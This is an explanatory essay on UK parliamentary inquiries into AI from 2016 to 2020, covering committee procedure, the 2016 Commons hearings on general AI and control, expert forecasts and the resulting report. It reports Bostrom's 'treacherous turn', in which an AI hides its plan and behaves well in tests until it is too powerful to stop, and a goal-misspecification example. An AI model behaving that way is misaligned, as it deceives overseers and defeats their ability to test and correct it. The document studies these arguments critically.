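# UK parliamentary inquiries into artificial intelligence, 2016–2020

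## Select committees, and the debate about advanced AI before 2016

Between 2016 and 2020, committees of the UK Parliament published three reports on artificial intelligence (AI). The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, whose members are MPs, published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* in 2016. The other two reports came from the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber. Its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in 2018, and another Lords committee followed that up in December 2020 with *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*.

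The three reports deal mostly with jobs, skills, data and ethics. But less than two years before the first inquiry opened, several famous scientists had warned in the press that machines might one day outthink people and escape their control. By the time it opened, Oxford and Cambridge had institutes studying that possibility, and some of their researchers gave evidence to the committees. The way committees work and the state of the debate when the inquiries began both affected what happened to that evidence.

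### How an inquiry runs

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject and reports to its House. It can make recommendations, but it cannot legislate or give orders to ministers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes in its explainer *Select committees* that only backbenchers may sit on one, so ministers take part only as witnesses.

Most inquiries follow roughly the same course, though there is no formal template. The committee first publishes terms of reference, which set out the questions it means to answer, and calls for written evidence. Anyone may reply, and academics, companies, lobby groups and members of the public commonly do. Parliament gives each published submission a number. The 2016 submission from Google DeepMind, the London AI company, is ROB0062, for instance. The committee then invites some people to give oral evidence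 at a hearing. Every question in the transcript is numbered, so "Q64" in a footnote refers to one exchange with one witness. Because all this is public, a reader can compare what witnesses told a committee with what the committee put in its report.

Members then agree on a text. Chairs usually want it to be unanimous, since a report backed by every party is more likely to win support. UK Parliament's leaflet *Select committee inquiries* describes consensus as the general rule and a vote as the exception. This preference for consensus probably leads committees to leave out some claims about the distant future, because omitting a claim is easier than settling a disagreement between experts.

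According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, the Government has undertaken to respond to a committee's report within two months where possible, and the committee may publish the response with its own comments or take further evidence. The Institute for Government says that replies often come later than promised. Either House may also debate the report.

The Lords inquiry into AI took nearly seventeen months from the committee's appointment to the debate on its report. The House appointed the committee on 29 June 2017. The committee called for evidence three weeks later, held hearings between October and December, and published its report on 16 April 2018. The UK government's formal response, *AI in the UK* (2018), followed on 28 June, 73 days after the report and a little past the deadline. Peers debated the report on 19 November, on a motion that the House "takes note" of it (Parallel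 Parliament, 2018).

Select committees have one strong formal power, to send for "persons, papers and records". It does not cover ministers, other MPs or peers, whom a committee can only invite, and the Institute for Government reports general agreement that committees have no real means of enforcing it against anyone else. They rely on goodwill and on the embarrassment that a refusal would cause. They also cannot force ministers to accept their recommendations. If ministers reject one, a committee can do little more than publish again, question them again or press for a debate.

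### The committees behind the reports

The three reports came from three different sorts of committee, and this affected who could chase the Government afterwards.

The Commons Science and Technology Committee was a departmental select committee. Such committees have up to eleven members and examine the spending, policy and administration of one part of government. This one examined the Government Office for Science, and it chose AI as a subject after ministers failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind their AI policy. A departmental select committee lasts for a whole parliament and can return to a topic at any time during it. At a general election, the committee ceases to exist and its unfinished inquiries stop. The next parliament's committee decides whether to resume them.

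Lords committees are organised by subject rather than by government department. Some cover a broad field, and the House reappoints them every session. Others examine one specific issue, report within about a year and then dissolve. Parliament now calls these special inquiry committees, but used to call them ad hoc committees. The Lords AI committee was of this kind. Backbench peers propose the subjects for special inquiries, and UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* records 45 proposals in a recent round, of which the House took up four.

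Once a special inquiry committee has reported, nobody is left to ask what ministers did in response. Peers raised this problem during a long review of the Lords committee system, as Parallel Parliament's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)* (2019) records. The Lords Liaison Committee manages the House's other committees. It advises the House on their resources, reviews their work and considers bids for special inquiries, as UK Parliament's *Liaison Committee (Lords)* sets out. To address the problem, it proposed in July 2019 to hold follow-up hearings itself, case by case, on the recommendations of committees that no longer existed.

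AI was the first subject to receive this kind of follow-up, according to *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence* (2020), a committee notice reposted by WiredGov. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's transcript shows that Lord Clement-Jones, the former chair of the AI committee, and several of its former members joined the chair, Lord McFall, at the opening session. Some of the people checking on the 2018 recommendations had therefore helped write them. This overlap helps with continuity but is less likely to prompt second thoughts about what the first inquiry chose to leave out.

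### Narrow AI, general AI and the vocabulary of risk

Narrow AI performs one task or a small range of tasks. The standard example in 2016 was AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that could only play the board game Go. It beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would match human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. An example would be a single system that could learn Go, translate a novel while understanding its meaning, and plan a laboratory experiment. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence defined narrow and general AI in much the same way, and used "AI" in its report to mean narrow AI unless it stated otherwise.

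A superintelligence, which is a more distant prospect, would far exceed human ability across almost all intellectual tasks. It might, for example, make scientific discoveries faster than all human researchers combined. A chess computer that no person can beat does not qualify, because it surpasses people only at chess.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its usual definition, which the University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* paraphrases as a threat of premature extinction for Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. People who reject talk of existential risk from AI may therefore still expect AI to do a great deal of harm.

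Alignment means making an AI system's goals and actions match what people intend and value. It fails in a small way if designers reward a cleaning robot whenever its camera detects no dirt, and the robot learns to cover the dirt.

### The case for worry, as the public met it in 2014

Two publications in 2014 brought worries about superintelligence to readers outside specialist circles. The shorter was an article in The Independent by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, titled *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence...'*. It appeared while the film *Transcendence*, about a machine superintelligence, was in cinemas. The four warned that dismissing the idea of machine superintelligence as science fiction would be a mistake, potentially the worst in history. The Huffington Post published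 a slightly different version, which MPs later quoted.

No physical law, they wrote, prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than human brains do. A machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, a possibility that the mathematician Irving Good had pointed out in 1965. Such a machine might eventually outsmart financial markets, out-invent human scientists and develop weapons that people could not understand. They argued that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone was working on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, two of them British.

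The first step is hard to dispute, but it only shows that such machines are possible. It does not show when they might arrive, and the article gives no date more exact than "the coming decades". The later argument also has a gap, because a machine that can outwit everybody would not necessarily try to, and the article barely explains why control would fail.

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, tried to fill that gap at book length. His central question was whether people could set the starting conditions of the first self-improving AI so that humanity would survive the "intelligence explosion" that followed. In one of his examples, an AI's final goal is to please its sponsor. The most effective way to do this may be to turn him into a "grinning idiot". The AI does so even though he would never have agreed to it, because its goal is his pleasure, not what he had in mind when he asked for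 it.

The next part of the example later mattered most in arguments about testing. Bostrom wrote that if the AI is already too powerful to stop, resistance will fail, and if it isn't, it may hide its plan until it is too powerful to stop. He called this the "treacherous turn". It implies that good behaviour during trials is weak evidence of safety, because a badly aligned system that understood its position would also behave well for as long as its makers could switch it off.

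This argument requires quite a lot to be true. The system must pursue a fixed final goal as far as it can, understand its overseers well enough to deceive them, and have some way to gain an advantage that nobody can reverse. Rapid self-improvement would provide one, which is why the speed of the intelligence explosion matters so much to the argument. If people could still shut the system down after its first bad act, the result would be a serious accident but probably not extinction.

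*Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), part of a Philosophical Disquisitions blog series on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" as the book's most important, but put wary quotation marks around "interesting" when describing how Bostrom argued there. Miles Brundage's review in the journal *Futures*, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), was warmer and called the book a seminal contribution. Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended the book by then, but Brundage found that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas were common.

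### The reply that general AI was remote

Many people who worked on AI thought all this was premature. Margaret Boden, professor of cognitive science at the University of Sussex, gave a lecture in Cambridge in June 2015 called *Human-level AI: Is it Looming or Illusory?*, and described what existing systems could do as "specialised tricks". The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee borrowed her phrase the next year, using machine translation as an example. Programs had become better at translating, but they struggled with syntax and did not understand the text. Understanding the text would take general AI, which did not exist, and the committee noted that people still disagreed about whether it ever could. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge expressed a similar view in written evidence to the Lords in 2017, which the peers cited for their statement that there had been "little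 to no progress" towards general AI.

Earlier failed predictions gave the sceptics some support. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence recounted that some experts in the 1960s had claimed the problem of machine intelligence would be solved "within a generation". In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, reviewing the field for the Science Research Council, doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century, if at all. Enthusiasm returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that follow rules taken from human specialists, and with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million British research effort. It had faded again by the end of the decade. The committee also cited Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, who had found that some histories exaggerate the early hype and that many computer scientists had made far more moderate forecasts. The failed predictions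 are therefore a weaker argument for scepticism than they seem.

It is also not clear how far the two sides disagreed. Both accepted that AlphaGo could only play Go, and Hawking and his co-authors were themselves discussing a timescale of decades. Even if general AI was not coming soon, that left open whether people could control it and whether research on control could wait until the machines were close. The two sides did disagree on that last question.

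### The institutes at Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom founded in 2005, was the oldest of the British institutes. Anders Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The institute was initially set up for three years, with money from James Martin, who saw the twenty-first century as "make or break" for humanity. In its first years it employed only three salaried researchers besides the director, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because grants were available for it.

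The institute came to focus on AI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest until it became *Superintelligence*. Sandberg dates the institute's turn towards AI to a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke and an early manuscript of the book circulated. The institute hired two technical researchers on AI safety over the next two years. In 2013 Stuart Russell gave the keynote at another of its conferences.

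Cambridge had the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The University of Oxford credits Bostrom's work with inspiring an existential risk centre at Cambridge and lists him as an external adviser to it, though in a document written to show the influence of Oxford's research. According to a University of Cambridge notice (2014), Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were members of the centre's advisory board. Three of the four scientists who told newspaper readers that more such institutes were needed were therefore advisers to one. This doesn't count against their argument, but it does mean that the people making it in Britain formed a small, closely connected group. The group was open to critics, since Boden gave her sceptical lecture at the same centre.

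The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also at Cambridge, dealt only with AI, but covered its opportunities as well as its risks over the coming decades. Peers from the Lords committee met its academics on a visit to Cambridge in November 2017. MPs had already questioned Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher from the Oxford institute, at a hearing in May 2016.

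## What MPs were told about advanced AI in 2016

The Commons committee held two hearings on robotics and AI, on 24 May and 28 June 2016. Cotton-Barratt appeared at the first. Of the twelve witnesses at the two hearings, he was the only one from an institute that studied the long-term risks of AI.

When the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for written evidence in March 2016, it asked about jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". It did not ask specifically about the risk of losing control of very capable machines, so anyone who wanted to write about that had to do so under the last of these topics.

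MPs raised the subject of advanced AI in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May. Across its 82 numbered questions, they mentioned *The Terminator*, a *Star Trek* film, Isaac Asimov's robot stories and *Demolition Man*. They also asked several times how anyone could check a machine that keeps learning, and the witnesses answered these questions much less well than the ones about films.

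### The first panel on general AI and control

Four people sat on the first panel. Nick Jennings, until recently a government chief scientific adviser, represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College spoke for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Rob Buckingham ran RACE, a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and Philip Nelson chaired Research Councils UK, which brought together the public funders of research.

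Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, opened with Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". She contrasted this with the view that general AI was still decades away and asked Jennings about the current state of AI. He replied that narrow AI was already in everyday use, for example in Facebook's friend suggestions and in voice recognition on phones. He said general AI of the kind shown in films was "an extremely long way away" because building it was an exceedingly difficult scientific and engineering problem, but he expected machines to become steadily more general in the meantime.

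Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, then asked whether the public feared that people were creating something they might not be able to control. Nelson called such fears understandable, but thought people could put them aside if the technology was verified and regulators managed it properly. He said driverless car trials in California had produced fewer accidents than ordinary driving. Dowd wanted a firmer basis than the claim that a mediocre driver is better than a bad one.

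He then asked how anyone could ensure that a system which learns and adapts is learning what its makers intended. This comes close to the alignment problem, although nobody on the panel called it that. Muggleton said that engineers needed a way to find exactly where a learning system had failed, so that they could retrain it. Until they had one, he said, the technology would lack the strength of other kinds of engineering.

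Jennings said that engineers can mathematically prove certain properties of software that stays the same after its release. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually does. For a lift, a safety property might be that the doors never open between floors, and a liveness property that the lift eventually comes when somebody calls it. Jennings considered such checks "largely doable" for static systems if people would pay for the tools. He said that scientists did not really know how to do this in general for systems that adapt, and that it needed basic research. Nelson agreed that this was a fundamental problem.

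A proof applies to the program that the engineer examined. If the program later changes as it learns from new data, the proof may no longer apply, unless the engineer has also proved something about every change the program could make.

Graham Stringer, another Labour MP, apologetically raised *The Terminator*, in which a weapons system called Skynet becomes self-aware and decides it no longer wants humans to look after it. He asked whether there was any danger, even in the middle distance, of AI getting out of control like that, "and, if not, why not?" Buckingham asked what he meant by middle distance. He accepted that people would invent amazing things over a very long time, but warned that science fiction distracted from the effects on jobs and growth now. He said "Terminator" was an awfully long way away, and Muggleton agreed. Jennings said nobody in the room would be troubled by such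 a thing in their lifetime, because the leap from existing technology was so difficult and nobody knew how to make it.

These answers all address when such machines might be built. Stringer had also asked why machines would not get out of control, and the fact that nobody can build a machine yet does not show that people could control it once it was built. He seems to have noticed this, because he said that it might still happen in the more distant future, and then that the panel was not ruling it out. Nelson answered that the future was hard to predict, and that if people used the technology well and regulated it properly, "those scenarios are headed off right away". But a few questions earlier, Nelson had agreed that verifying learning systems was an unsolved scientific problem, and regulating them properly would presumably depend on solving it.

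The film made the question easier to dismiss than it should have been. Skynet becomes conscious and turns against people, so a witness can fairly reply, as Buckingham more or less did, that such stories are really about human consciousness. Bostrom's argument requires only a very capable system with a badly chosen goal, whether or not it is conscious, and nobody put that version to the panel.

Dowd came nearer to it when he asked about Asimov's laws of robotics. In Asimov's stories, robots obey a ranked set of laws, the first of which forbids them to harm people or to let people come to harm through inaction. Dowd asked whether engineers could build in a similar prohibition that overrode every other instruction. Buckingham said that the stories explored how the laws break down. That is a good reason to doubt the scheme, but he then moved on to human behaviour. Nelson said that a workshop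 had replaced Asimov's laws with five new principles of robotics. He was reluctant to recite them and referred the committee to a website. Neither said whether engineers could build such a prohibition into a learning system. Blackwood thanked the panel and steered the meeting away from what she called "the apocalyptic abyss".

Although Jennings had placed general AI in the distant future, he wanted public engagement to begin straight away. He offered as a model the Warnock inquiry into human fertilisation, which led to a regulator, and contrasted it with genetically modified plants, where public engagement had started too late. Cotton-Barratt, who disagreed with Jennings about how soon the technology might come, told the committee something quite similar later that day.

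### Cotton-Barratt's forecast and the surveys behind it

Cotton-Barratt shared the second panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against the harm caused by weapons. Moyes immediately said that general AI was not his area, and much of the session was about autonomous weapons.

Blackwood asked both men how close general-purpose machines were. Cotton-Barratt said it was extremely hard to be confident about this. Like the first panel, he expected significant advances within five years, with large benefits. He called human-level ability in almost all domains a "hypothesis" about the long term. He then gave the only numerical forecast of general AI at either hearing. Across several surveys of people who work on AI, the average expert thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050. There might be a 10% chance of seeing it within the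 2020s.

He did not name the surveys, and no member asked which ones he meant, how many people had answered or what the question had been. Without those details, a listener cannot tell how far to trust the figures.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but he thought outsiders should still take their judgment seriously because they know the technology better. That is reasonable, but researchers can understand current systems without knowing how long an unsolved problem will take. The over-optimistic researchers of the 1960s also knew their technology better than outsiders did.

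An average can also hide disagreement. If half the experts in a survey think advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and the other half say 2070, the mean is 2050, which none of them chose. If most experts had instead answered close to 2045, the summary MPs heard would look much the same. Agreement between several surveys is reassuring only if researchers asked different people, and perhaps only if they asked in different ways. The forecast also depends heavily on how advanced AI is defined. An AI that can do almost everything a person can, including physical work, might come much later than one that can do only the intellectual tasks.

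The figures concern the arrival of human-level AI. They do not give the probability that people would lose control of it, which is what Stringer had asked about.

Even with these reservations, the figures are hard to reconcile with what the first panel had told MPs. Some people might call thirty years "an extremely long way away", but Jennings had also said that nobody in the room would be troubled in their lifetime, and some of those present could expect to be alive in 2050. He was talking about a machine like Skynet, and human-level AI might arrive without causing that kind of trouble. But the reason he gave was that the technology was too remote, and the surveys suggested that many of his colleagues were less sure of that. His panel had finished by then, so nobody asked him to respond.

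The chair repeated the 10% figure to Moyes as though it were settled. He then quoted the article in which Hawking and his colleagues wrote that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and asked whether such a polarised position was helpful. Cotton-Barratt answered that the outcome could also fall somewhere in the middle. He thought AI deserved attention because a technology able to transform society is extremely important even if it is decades off, and because people might find ways to make the good outcomes more likely. He added that Britain led the world in this research, naming his own institute and the two Cambridge centres, and that he knew of no other academic centres working on it. He was praising his own field, and the committee later repeated the claim in its report.

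### What he asked legislators to do

Blackwood asked what legislators should be thinking about immediately. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early to settle the long-term questions and that legislators should not try. But they were about to write rules for the systems of the next few years, and he said those rules should remain "robust to possibly quite radical improvements in capabilities". Rules tend to stay in place once they are set, so one that suits only today's machines may still be in force when the machines have changed. In its short account of his evidence, the Future of Humanity Institute summarised his point as being that governments should not act on an unstated assumption that AI has a clear upper limit, and reported that he preferred broad principles to narrow recommendations.

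Cotton-Barratt gave MPs no example of a rule that would fail this test. One might be a law requiring a doctor to approve every treatment a computer recommends. This works while the doctor can follow the computer's reasoning. If the computer becomes much better than the doctor and its reasoning becomes impossible to follow, the doctor may simply approve everything, and the law will no longer protect anybody. A robust version would state the purpose of the approval, so that regulators could change the method when approval no longer served that purpose. However, broad principles are easy to agree on but hard to enforce, and Cotton-Barratt didn't say how Parliament should balance the two.

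Stringer then asked Cotton-Barratt, as Dowd had asked the first panel, how anyone can verify that a system which adapts, learns and plans is still doing what its makers intended. Cotton-Barratt said this needed more research, because people understood the underlying algorithms but not how the systems reached their decisions. He gave the example of Go, which Muggleton had raised earlier, saying that people could describe in general terms how the machine learned to play, but not how it thought about the game.

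Stringer was not satisfied, and said he wasn't sure he understood either the questions or the answers. He asked how there could be accountability if nobody knew why a system had reached its conclusion. Cotton-Barratt called this a real obstacle and distinguished between degrees of transparency. He said a system could be transparent to its programmers but not to its users or the public, and that people could understand its reasoning in outline or in fine detail. The more detail they could see, the more confidence they could have in the system.

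Asked whether opacity would limit uses such as surgery, he replied "It could", which Stringer called a political answer. He then said that people might accept an opaque automated system if statistics showed that it was safer than doing without it, but that this had a drawback, and perhaps we should be unhappy with them for accepting it. He did not explain the drawback further. One possible reason is that statistics describe a system's record under past conditions. A surgical robot with an excellent record might still fail badly with a kind of patient it had never treated, and if nobody can see how it decides, nobody can identify those patients in advance.

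Blackwood suggested that most people would never understand the algorithms, but might learn to trust a verification process between them and the machine that confirmed it had not learned to do something different. She asked how far off such a process was. Cotton-Barratt thought it would be a useful tool. He knew of a little work on the general properties such a system would need, but did not know how much research there was on adding it to existing machine learning. Blackwood asked whether it was too early for this research or whether too few people were doing it.

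He said that, mostly, too few people were doing this research. He conceded that for most technologies he would think it too early to start, because such research becomes easier as the technology gets closer and there are real systems to work with. He made an exception for AI only because its effects could be so extreme.

This was probably the most important argument he gave the committee, but it is incomplete. High stakes are a reason to start early only if early work is useful, which it would not be if researchers in 2016 could learn nothing about systems that did not exist yet. There must also be a reason not to wait, such as a risk that the technology will arrive before researchers can make it safe. His estimate of a 10% chance in the 2020s was part of such a reason, because it meant a 10% chance that fewer than fourteen years remained to solve a problem that the first panel had called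 fundamental. He said little about whether early work would help. The best support for that may have come from Jennings and Muggleton, who wanted research on verifying the learning systems that already existed, which could begin without any view about general AI.

The next exchange was about how much autonomy machines should have. Cotton-Barratt doubted that anyone could settle this in 2016, because part of the answer changes with the technology. Ten years earlier, he said, it would have been unreasonable to allow autonomous cars. For much more capable systems, he suggested letting machines make small decisions alone but keeping a human "meaningfully in the loop" for sufficiently important ones. Earlier, when discussing weapons, he had suggested that a decision to take a life might be a natural place to draw the line, but said he wasn't sure.

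A human in the loop is a safeguard only if they understand what they are approving, so this principle depends on the transparency that Cotton-Barratt had just described as missing. Someone also has to decide which decisions are important. If the machine does this, no human will review the important decisions it wrongly classes as unimportant.

The Conservative member Chris Green was the first to use the term "value alignment". He said that in years to come people would want it between a system and their moral codes, and asked how anyone would design that. Cotton-Barratt told him that many of the people who worried about the longer-term effects of AI were researching this question. He said that once systems were too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did, people would still want the systems' actions to match human interests. Researchers, he said, were at the stage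 of writing agendas that broke the problem into smaller questions. Green replied that social scientists should work alongside the engineers so that morality did not lag behind the technology, and Cotton-Barratt agreed.

In his last answer he asked the Government to support research into the eventual impacts of AI, in universities or perhaps through internal studies. He said that making machines act in line with human interests might turn out to be easy or hard, and that reasonable people held both views. He did not think anyone should "just assume" it was easy.

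He was careful, perhaps too careful for his purpose. He never used the word "extinction", and the phrase "existential risk" appeared in his evidence only in the name of the Cambridge centre. He did not explain how a misaligned system might defeat the people who tried to correct it, or why good behaviour in tests might prove little, and no member asked him. Stringer had put the "Terminator" question to four people who did not study loss of control, but he asked the one witness who did about verification and surgery. The committee therefore heard that alignment was an open problem, but not the argument for why failure might be catastrophic.

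### The second hearing

General AI took up much less time on 28 June. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for that day is mostly about jobs, education and British industry, but Blackwood again began by asking how close general-purpose machines were.

Nobody on the first panel thought advanced AI was close. Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the Government's innovation agency, said that some of the things in science fiction films were probably still a long way away. Rose Luckin, of University College London, said that researchers were very close to effective systems for specific tasks but a long way from general intelligence. Michael Osborne, who worked on machine learning at Oxford, called general AI "a very distant prospect" and was the only one to explain why in any detail. He said that recent progress had come less from fundamental advances in algorithms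 than from finding narrow, well-defined tasks for existing ones.

Osborne's own example makes this less decisive. He said people had long thought translation could not be automated, until researchers gathered enormous collections of translated text and began to make progress. He meant to show that a well-chosen dataset can make a task possible for an algorithm. But the example also shows that experts misjudged what existing methods could do with more data, which is a reason to be a little less confident that other tasks are out of reach.

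Tania Mathias, a Conservative MP, asked how anyone could check that a system which plans and learns was still working as its makers intended, and described this as "the Hollywood question". Osborne disagreed with the label and called it a critical question for machine learning. He said researchers had concentrated on slightly improving scores on well-defined problems and had treated understanding the resulting algorithms as secondary. He thought they could achieve proper verification and that some techniques suited it better than others. He criticised deep learning, one of the most successful recent methods, because he did not think it suited verification well.

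Mathias then asked whether it was possible to build intelligence aligned with human values. Osborne said the difficulty was understanding what human values are. Machine learning had advanced by picking out problems with clear right and wrong answers, he said, and it was much harder to imagine an algorithm that could understand everything a person wants and work towards it. The discussion ended after this answer. Osborne was as sceptical as any witness that general AI would arrive soon, yet his answer supports Cotton-Barratt's warning more than any other testimony does.

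Later that afternoon Dave Coplin of Microsoft described a real case of a learning system doing what its makers did not want. Microsoft had released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, and withdrawn it after 16 hours because users had taught it to say appalling things. Dowd asked how none of the company's clever people had foreseen this. Coplin admitted naivety and said that Tay, as a research project, had not gone through the same rigour as a product. He said Tay had in a sense done what it was supposed to do, but Microsoft had not built in controls on what it could say.

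He also said that a very similar Microsoft chatbot in China had held over 40 million conversations without users ever leading it astray. Microsoft had therefore learned little from a long and apparently excellent record in one setting about what would happen in another. The failure was embarrassing rather than dangerous because Tay was only a chatbot and Microsoft could switch it off. Tay illustrated the problem that Dowd and Stringer kept raising better than Skynet did, but nobody at the hearing connected Tay to that problem.

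Near the end, Blackwood returned to verification, said the committee had heard no positive comments about that research so far, and asked Coplin where Microsoft was on it. He said he wasn't familiar with the area. The last witness, Mike Wilson of the robot maker ABB, thought the more troubling technologies were probably a long way from reality, but that people should be thinking about them now.

### The written evidence

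The committee also received 67 written submissions, including one from the Law Society and one from a group of 61 primary school children. A few came from the people most worried about advanced AI.

The main submission, ROB0052, came jointly from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. They proposed a "Warnock-style" commission as the best way to use British expertise on the implications of AI, and Future Advocacy suggested the same. Jennings, a leading sceptic about the timing of general AI, had praised the Warnock precedent at the May hearing. Jennings and the institutes most concerned about general AI therefore both wanted to follow the example of an inquiry that had examined a new technology early. One advantage of such a commission is that it doesn't require prior agreement on when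 general AI might arrive.

Cotton-Barratt had been more hesitant. When Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, asked him in May whether AI needed its own ethics council, he replied that the planned council for data science was probably about right for now and that the question might need revisiting in a few years. In a written note (ROB0074), he recommended involving a broad community of AI researchers, social scientists, ethicists, industry and government ministries.

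The Global Priorities Project also sent its own submission, ROB0051. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited it for an episode in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, when the program played a move so unusual that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned. The move helped it win. The episode illustrates opacity, because the people watching could not tell a brilliant move from a fault until they saw how the game turned out.

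Nobody disputed that general AI was still undeveloped. MPs cited the Royal Society on this point, as well as the philosopher Huw Price (ROB0031), a co-founder of the Cambridge existential risk centre. Google DeepMind (ROB0062) told the committee about its ethics board and raised the possible use of AI in lethal autonomous weapons.

Several organisations with no particular interest in superintelligence were as worried about verification as the witnesses had been. Innovate UK saw "no clear paths" for verifying autonomous systems whose behaviour changes over time. David Lane, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, wrote that traditional methods could not extend to such systems. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the UK Computing Research Committee (UKCRC) said in a joint response that it was critical for people to be able to test and validate AI systems,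 including their safety and ethical compliance, before deployment. The AAAI had over 3,000 members and described itself as the largest AI society in the world. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds coordinated the AAAI's part of the response after consulting a selection of its members, so it probably reflects a fairly broad range of professional opinion.

The UK Robotics and Autonomous Systems Network, a group of robotics researchers, called verification "extremely challenging" because designers increasingly intended their systems to learn and improve after deployment. Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, wanted investigators to be able to inspect the logic behind a decision that proved disastrously wrong. These two submissions should not count as fully independent. Winfield explained in *Written evidence submitted to the UK Parliamentary Select Committee* that he had drafted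 his paper at the request of the network and one of the research councils, and that the network had included a shortened version in its own response.

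## The Commons report of October 2016 and the Government's reply

The Commons committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016. Most of its 99 paragraphs are about jobs, skills, ethics and the Government's neglect of robotics. Only a few sentences mention the evidence on general AI and loss of control, and most of them are in passages about other subjects.

### How the inquiry began and who finished it

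As part of its "evidence check" work, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the Government for a statement of the evidence behind government AI policy. When the Government failed to produce one, the MPs opened their own inquiry. They observed that policymakers tend to study new technologies too late to influence them, and hoped that the inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant".

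Two of the four questions in the Commons committee's call for evidence were partly about the Government's performance: how it was preparing skills and training for changes in the job market, and what more it should do to keep UK research at the forefront. The other two covered social and economic opportunities, and social, legal and ethical issues.

The 67 submissions came from 65 named people and organisations, because Innovate UK and Rose Luckin each sent two. No minister was among the 12 witnesses, and the Government gave its evidence in writing. It first said that discussion of the wider effects of robotics involved experts in law and computer science, the national academies and several other bodies. The committee pointed out that the Government had not included itself. When MPs asked about its role, the Government said that it had one "in managing and mitigating any risks that might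 arise".

On 6 June, between the two hearings, Nicola Blackwood and two other members, Victoria Borwick and Matt Warman, visited Google DeepMind in London. They met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. According to the note of the visit at the back of the report, the company showed them a program that had taught itself to play Atari games and explained how AlphaGo had trained for its match. It also described an app for detecting kidney injury, which did not use AI. The note does not mention general AI, although DeepMind's founders had set up the company to build it.

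The last item in the note is safety, where the company stressed "safe exploration", meaning ways for a learning system to experiment without doing serious damage. Such a system learns partly by trying new things. A bad experiment in an Atari game loses a few points, but a robot experimenting in the same way on a hospital ward could hurt somebody.

Blackwood stopped chairing the committee on 19 July, three weeks after the last hearing, and Tania Mathias took over as interim chair. Only five members attended the meeting on 13 September to agree the report: Mathias, Borwick, Warman, Chris Green and Carol Monaghan. Blackwood, who had opened both hearings by asking about general AI, was absent, as were Jim Dowd and Graham Stringer, who had pressed hardest on whether people could control a machine that learns. The minutes show no amendments or votes. The MPs most interested in control therefore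 took no part in the formal decision, though their absence may have made no difference, since members can usually comment on drafts beforehand.

### Jobs, skills and robotics

The committee found no consensus on whether AI would reduce employment. Deloitte noted that employment in the UK had more than doubled over 150 years of profound technological change. The Global Priorities Project, one of the groups behind the joint submission on long-term risk, suggested that jobs people could not yet imagine might replace those lost to automation, as had happened in the industrial revolution.

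Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford had estimated that 35% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. The Bank of England estimated that up to 15 million jobs could be at risk. Angus Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte warned MPs that Frey and Osborne had worked "purely from a technology point of view", leaving out the cost of the machines, the difficulty of introducing them and the resistance they might meet. The 35% is therefore an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might become able to do, which is probably higher than the share that employers would automate.

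Low-paid workers seemed the most exposed. In Deloitte's modelling, jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times more vulnerable than jobs paying £100,000 or more. Wholesale and retail had the most jobs at high risk, nearly 2.2 million, or 59% of the sector's workforce. The share in transport and storage was 74%.

Nobody knew how fast this would happen. Tony Prescott, a professor at Sheffield, expected the effects to take several decades, which would give people time to adapt. The committee also printed, without comment, a claim by the consultancy McKinsey that the transformation was ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution and 300 times its scale, "or roughly 3,000 times the impact". McKinsey seems to have reached the last figure by multiplying the other two, which is a strange way to measure impact.

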